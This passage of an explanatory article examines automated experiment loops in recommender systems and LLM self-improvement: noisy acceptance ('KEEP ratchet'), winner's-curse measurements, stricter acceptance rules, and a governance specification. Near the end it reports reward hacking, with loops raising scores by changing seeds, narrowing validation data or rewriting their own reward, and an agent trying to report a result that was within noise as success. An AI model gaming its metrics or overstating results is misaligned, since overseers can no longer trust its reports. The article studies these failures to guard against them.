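In three weeks the system generated 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for launch. Kuaishou reports a total gain of 0.561% in time spent in the app and more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. If about 90 of the 100 tested changes had no effect, an ordinary two-sided 5% test would produce about two of the ten wins by chance. The engineers also required a minimum effect, which should lower that number.

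Ten positive results in three weeks is few enough for people to examine each one carefully. They would have far more to review if the loop escalated every alarm, including those on changes that had not improved anything. Reviewers also need the authority to reject a change. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because its test results were good, despite the doubts of people who had tried it.

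### What the two designs leave out

AutoLR applies its veto to recorded data, before engineers choose which candidates enter an A/B test, whereas AgentX applies its exchange score to live results. Their success rates therefore do not show which rule is better. Even the strictest offline veto also cannot check for refunds or complaints, because no user has seen the change yet.

Neither company reports how its launches affected users' satisfaction, regret or complaints. NetEase's published results all measure consumption. In one detailed case from *AgentX*, the agent gave more weight to videos that people shared, saved or replayed. Its first attempt raised watch time by 0.021% but lowered active devices by 0.023%. The agent judged the result too noisy and added a quality threshold, because bait can also attract shares. The second attempt raised watch time by 0.071%. Kuaishou describes the user-experience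 guardrails as stable, without naming them or giving figures.

A third system, also tested at Kuaishou, combines a veto before launch with an exchange afterwards. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, filter out proposals that break hard constraints, test the best one, and score the result as

$$U = \sum_{j} w_j\,\rho_j\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \max(0,\, -\rho_k\Delta_k)$$

The first sum covers the core metrics and the second covers the guardrails. Δ is a measured change, ρ shrinks it towards zero if the evidence is weak, and λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. Unlike the plain weighted sum, this score does not rise when a guardrail metric improves.

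The agent's fifth strategy raised the value of sales by 4.8%, with an interval from 2.4% to 7.3%. Jiang and colleagues report positive changes in all four guardrail metrics (watch time, live-stream sales, platform sales and platform orders), but the intervals for all four include zero. The interval for platform sales, for instance, runs from a fall of 0.38% to a rise of 0.76%. The sales and order guardrails protect Kuaishou's other revenue, and watch time is at best an indirect sign of whether shoppers liked what they saw or bought.

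### The KEEP ratchet

A wrong KEEP does more damage in a loop than a wrong launch does in a single experiment, because later candidates build on it. NetEase's engineers call this the *KEEP ratchet*. Suppose the current model's true score is 0.7000, and a change that has no effect happens to measure 0.7012. A loop with a threshold of 0.001 would keep that change.

If the loop reuses the lucky 0.7012 as the score of its new starting point, a later change with a true gain of 0.001 will measure about 0.7010 and fail. If it measures the starting point again, this problem goes away, but the log still shows an improvement that never happened. The loop can also accept slightly harmful changes because of lucky measurements. If it kept 30 changes that each measured +0.0011 but actually lowered the score by 0.0002, the log would show a total gain of 0.033 while the model's true score had fallen by 0.006.

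The audit could not establish how often this happened at NetEase, but it found the conditions for it. A single run could change the starting point, the noise calibration was switched off, and no reusable record of run-to-run variation existed. Many of the original thresholds were also missing, so the auditors applied a common one of 0.001 to all the data:

| | Main feed | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
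| Evaluations with a measured change in score | 810 | 773 |
| Width of the middle half of those changes | 0.00126 | 0.00120 |
| Share above 0.001 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Share the loop kept | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The threshold is therefore smaller than the ordinary spread between candidates. *AutoLR* cautions that this spread mixes real differences with noise, so it can't show how many changes were kept by luck. Without a separate figure for the noise, the progress in the log could be almost entirely real or almost entirely luck. The loop kept about 70 changes. By a rough calculation, if no change had any effect and the noise in a comparison had a standard deviation of 0.0006, about 76 of the 1,586 evaluations would have crossed the threshold by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.00025, practically none would have.

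The engineers propose raising the threshold as measured noise increases and requiring a repeat run under the same conditions before a change becomes the new starting point. If no noise estimate existed, the loop would keep no changes. PACK would hold promising changes in the meantime. None of these proposals has been tested yet. NetEase's users are partly protected because people decide what enters an A/B test and what launches, so the immediate harm is that the search goes in the wrong direction.

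### How much does confirmation help?

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the size of the problem in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. The models proposed four rewrites at a time, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the models on 600 questions that the loop did not use. When the loop selected on the same 16 questions throughout, its final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

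The exaggeration persisted when a loop started from good instructions, as it would in a mature product. In one such loop with 16 questions, the reported gain was 12.5 points on one task, where real accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and 14.1 points on another, where real accuracy did not change.

One possible remedy is a stricter acceptance rule. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The loop starts with one unit of wealth, tests the old and new versions on the same questions, and counts only the questions that exactly one version gets right. Each win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The loop keeps the change only if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. A change that is no better than the current version has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, however often the loop checks.

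Shawn hid one real improvement among noisy proposals. A simple rule that kept whatever scored higher wrongly kept proposals 30–42% of the time, while the betting rule kept only the real improvement. When the real improvement was smaller, the betting rule's caution meant it gained only 14 points of accuracy, compared with 18 for the simple rule.

Hu and Tang, however, found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat the simple one over whole runs. One rule, which chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, finished 1.6 points behind the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Shawn had also found that loops could get worse when no real gain was available, but this did not happen in Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs.

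The split rule gets no extra data, though, and uses half of an already small set for each step. A product loop can instead confirm a winner on new users. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are real improvements, each with an 80% chance of passing a test, and the other 90 do nothing, each with a 5% chance of passing. On average, one test keeps 8 real improvements and 4.5 useless changes. After a second test on new users, 6.4 real improvements and 0.2 useless changes remain. Only the winners need the second test, so confirmation adds about an eighth to the number of tests. It loses a fifth of the real improvements found, but cuts the share of useless changes among those kept from 36% to 3%.

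A loop also needs an unbiased measure of its total progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 questions not used in selection, which took about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. This removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

### Testing a rule on past experiments

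An operator with an archive of A/B tests can compare decision rules before giving one to a loop. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how Netflix did this with 123 tests. The researchers divided the users in each test into parts, used a rule to choose the winner from the data in all but one part, and measured the winner's effect on the north-star metric in the remaining part. Because the winner is chosen and measured on different users, a lucky result during selection doesn't inflate the measured effect.

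The researchers compared Netflix's existing rule, which launched the version with the largest significant gain on an established proxy, with two alternatives based on a new proxy. The better alternative considered versions with a significant result on either proxy and launched the one with the largest gain on the new proxy. The researchers estimated that this rule would have increased the total gain by 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted it. It looked far better than the other alternative when the same data were used to choose versions and measure their gains, but the two were close when the data were split.

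The method could also compare a veto with an exchange score. But it would score them only on the north-star metric, so a rule that trades away users' trust would look good unless the comparison also measured trust. An operator could add refunds and survey answers to the comparison. The archive also comes from changes that people proposed, and a loop may propose different ones.

### A specification for the recipe app

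The specification below uses a veto for the loop's own decisions and lets people grant exceptions. No study has compared the four rules by their effects on users, so this choice is a judgement. The main reason is that a loop can search for changes that exploit a bad exchange rate on a larger scale than a person who grants a few exceptions a month.

| Part | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Subscribers cook good dinners more often | Judgement |
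| Primary outcome | Dinners marked as cooked per subscriber per week, counting at most five | Ceilings can reduce noise; the measure and the number five are judgement |
| Guardrails | Each test must rule out a fall in retention of more than 0.5 points, a rise in refunds of more than 10%, and a rise in total waiting time of more than 1% | Established statistics; the margins are judgement |
| Yearly limits | Retention may fall by at most one point in total, and refunds may rise by at most 10% | Arithmetic and simulations; the sizes are judgement |
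| Criteria | No false claims; leaving takes no more steps than joining; in a monthly survey, at least 60% say that the suggestions suited them | Experiments show that usage data miss such harms; the standards are judgement |
| Time horizon | Two weeks per test, and a six-month holdout group for the combined effect | Mixed evidence, since most short tests agree with longer ones but some reverse |
| Confirmation | Every winner repeats its test on new users before it becomes the starting point | Arithmetic and indirect experiments |
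| Actions ruled out | Charging without consent; changing prices or cancellation pages without approval; editing metrics, logs or the choice of users | Partly law, partly observed failures |
| Changes to the goal | Only named people may make them, in writing | Common practice; little direct evidence |
| Stopping | Fixed conditions that the agent cannot alter | Case evidence; the numbers are judgement |

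The 10% margin for refunds is wider than the 2% limit in the earlier example because that example treated the effects as exact, whereas a test can only estimate them. Suppose subscribers cook two of the app's dinners a week on average, with a standard deviation of two, and 1% of them ask for a refund during a test. With three guardrails and Spotify's correction, each test needs about 220,000 subscribers per group to have an 80% chance of shipping a 1% improvement. At that size, 10% is about the narrowest refund margin that a harmless change can reliably pass. A 2% margin would require more than 5 million subscribers per group.

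The wider margin still stops version A, which would pass both the test and the confirmation less than 1% of the time. The test has to rule out a rise above 10%, and it rarely can when the true rise is 9%. Reviewers should reject B before any user sees it. A drawback of this specification is that C has about a 30% chance of passing both rounds, because a gain of 0.6% is hard to detect. The operator could hold C in reserve, as AutoLR's PACK does, and test it together with other small improvements.

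The loop could increase taps on the "cooked it" button by making the button larger, which would raise the primary outcome without getting subscribers to cook more. The operator should therefore check the taps against a separate Friday survey of what subscribers cooked. If taps rise over a quarter but reported dinners do not, the outcome has stopped tracking the goal.

It matters who may change the goal, because a loop can raise its score by changing how the score is measured. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on a research loop for robot navigation, lists changing random seeds and narrowing the validation data as known ways to do this. As a remedy, it records each experiment's prediction and result in a log that the agents cannot edit. In *RecHarness* (2026), human experts specify the objective, the validation metric and the kinds of change the system may try. AutoLR checks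 before training that a proposal does not change the objective or the evaluation code. YouTube's reward persona, by contrast, can rewrite the reward its model learns from.

For the recipe app, the agent may suggest a new metric or margin but should have no write access to either. A small group that includes someone responsible for customer support should approve each change. The group should record the date and reasons for the change and start new comparisons from that point, since scores under the old and new definitions shouldn't be plotted as a single series. It should also review the whole specification after every 200 tests.

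The loop should pause at once if it uses up a yearly limit, if the monthly survey falls below 60%, or if anyone finds that it has taken a forbidden action. A person then uses the holdout group to decide whether to roll back changes.

The loop should stop searching when further testing is no longer worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues stop theirs when improvements level off, the budget runs out or the guardrails allow no further changes. An agent may misjudge when to stop. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes one that tried to finish with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. An external check blocked this, and the agent had to continue. In another run, the same kind of check extended the search and then kept the baseline because the search had found nothing better. The recipe app could end a search after 100 tests without a confirmed gain.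 The number is arbitrary, but the operator should choose it before the search begins and accept "no change" as a successful result.
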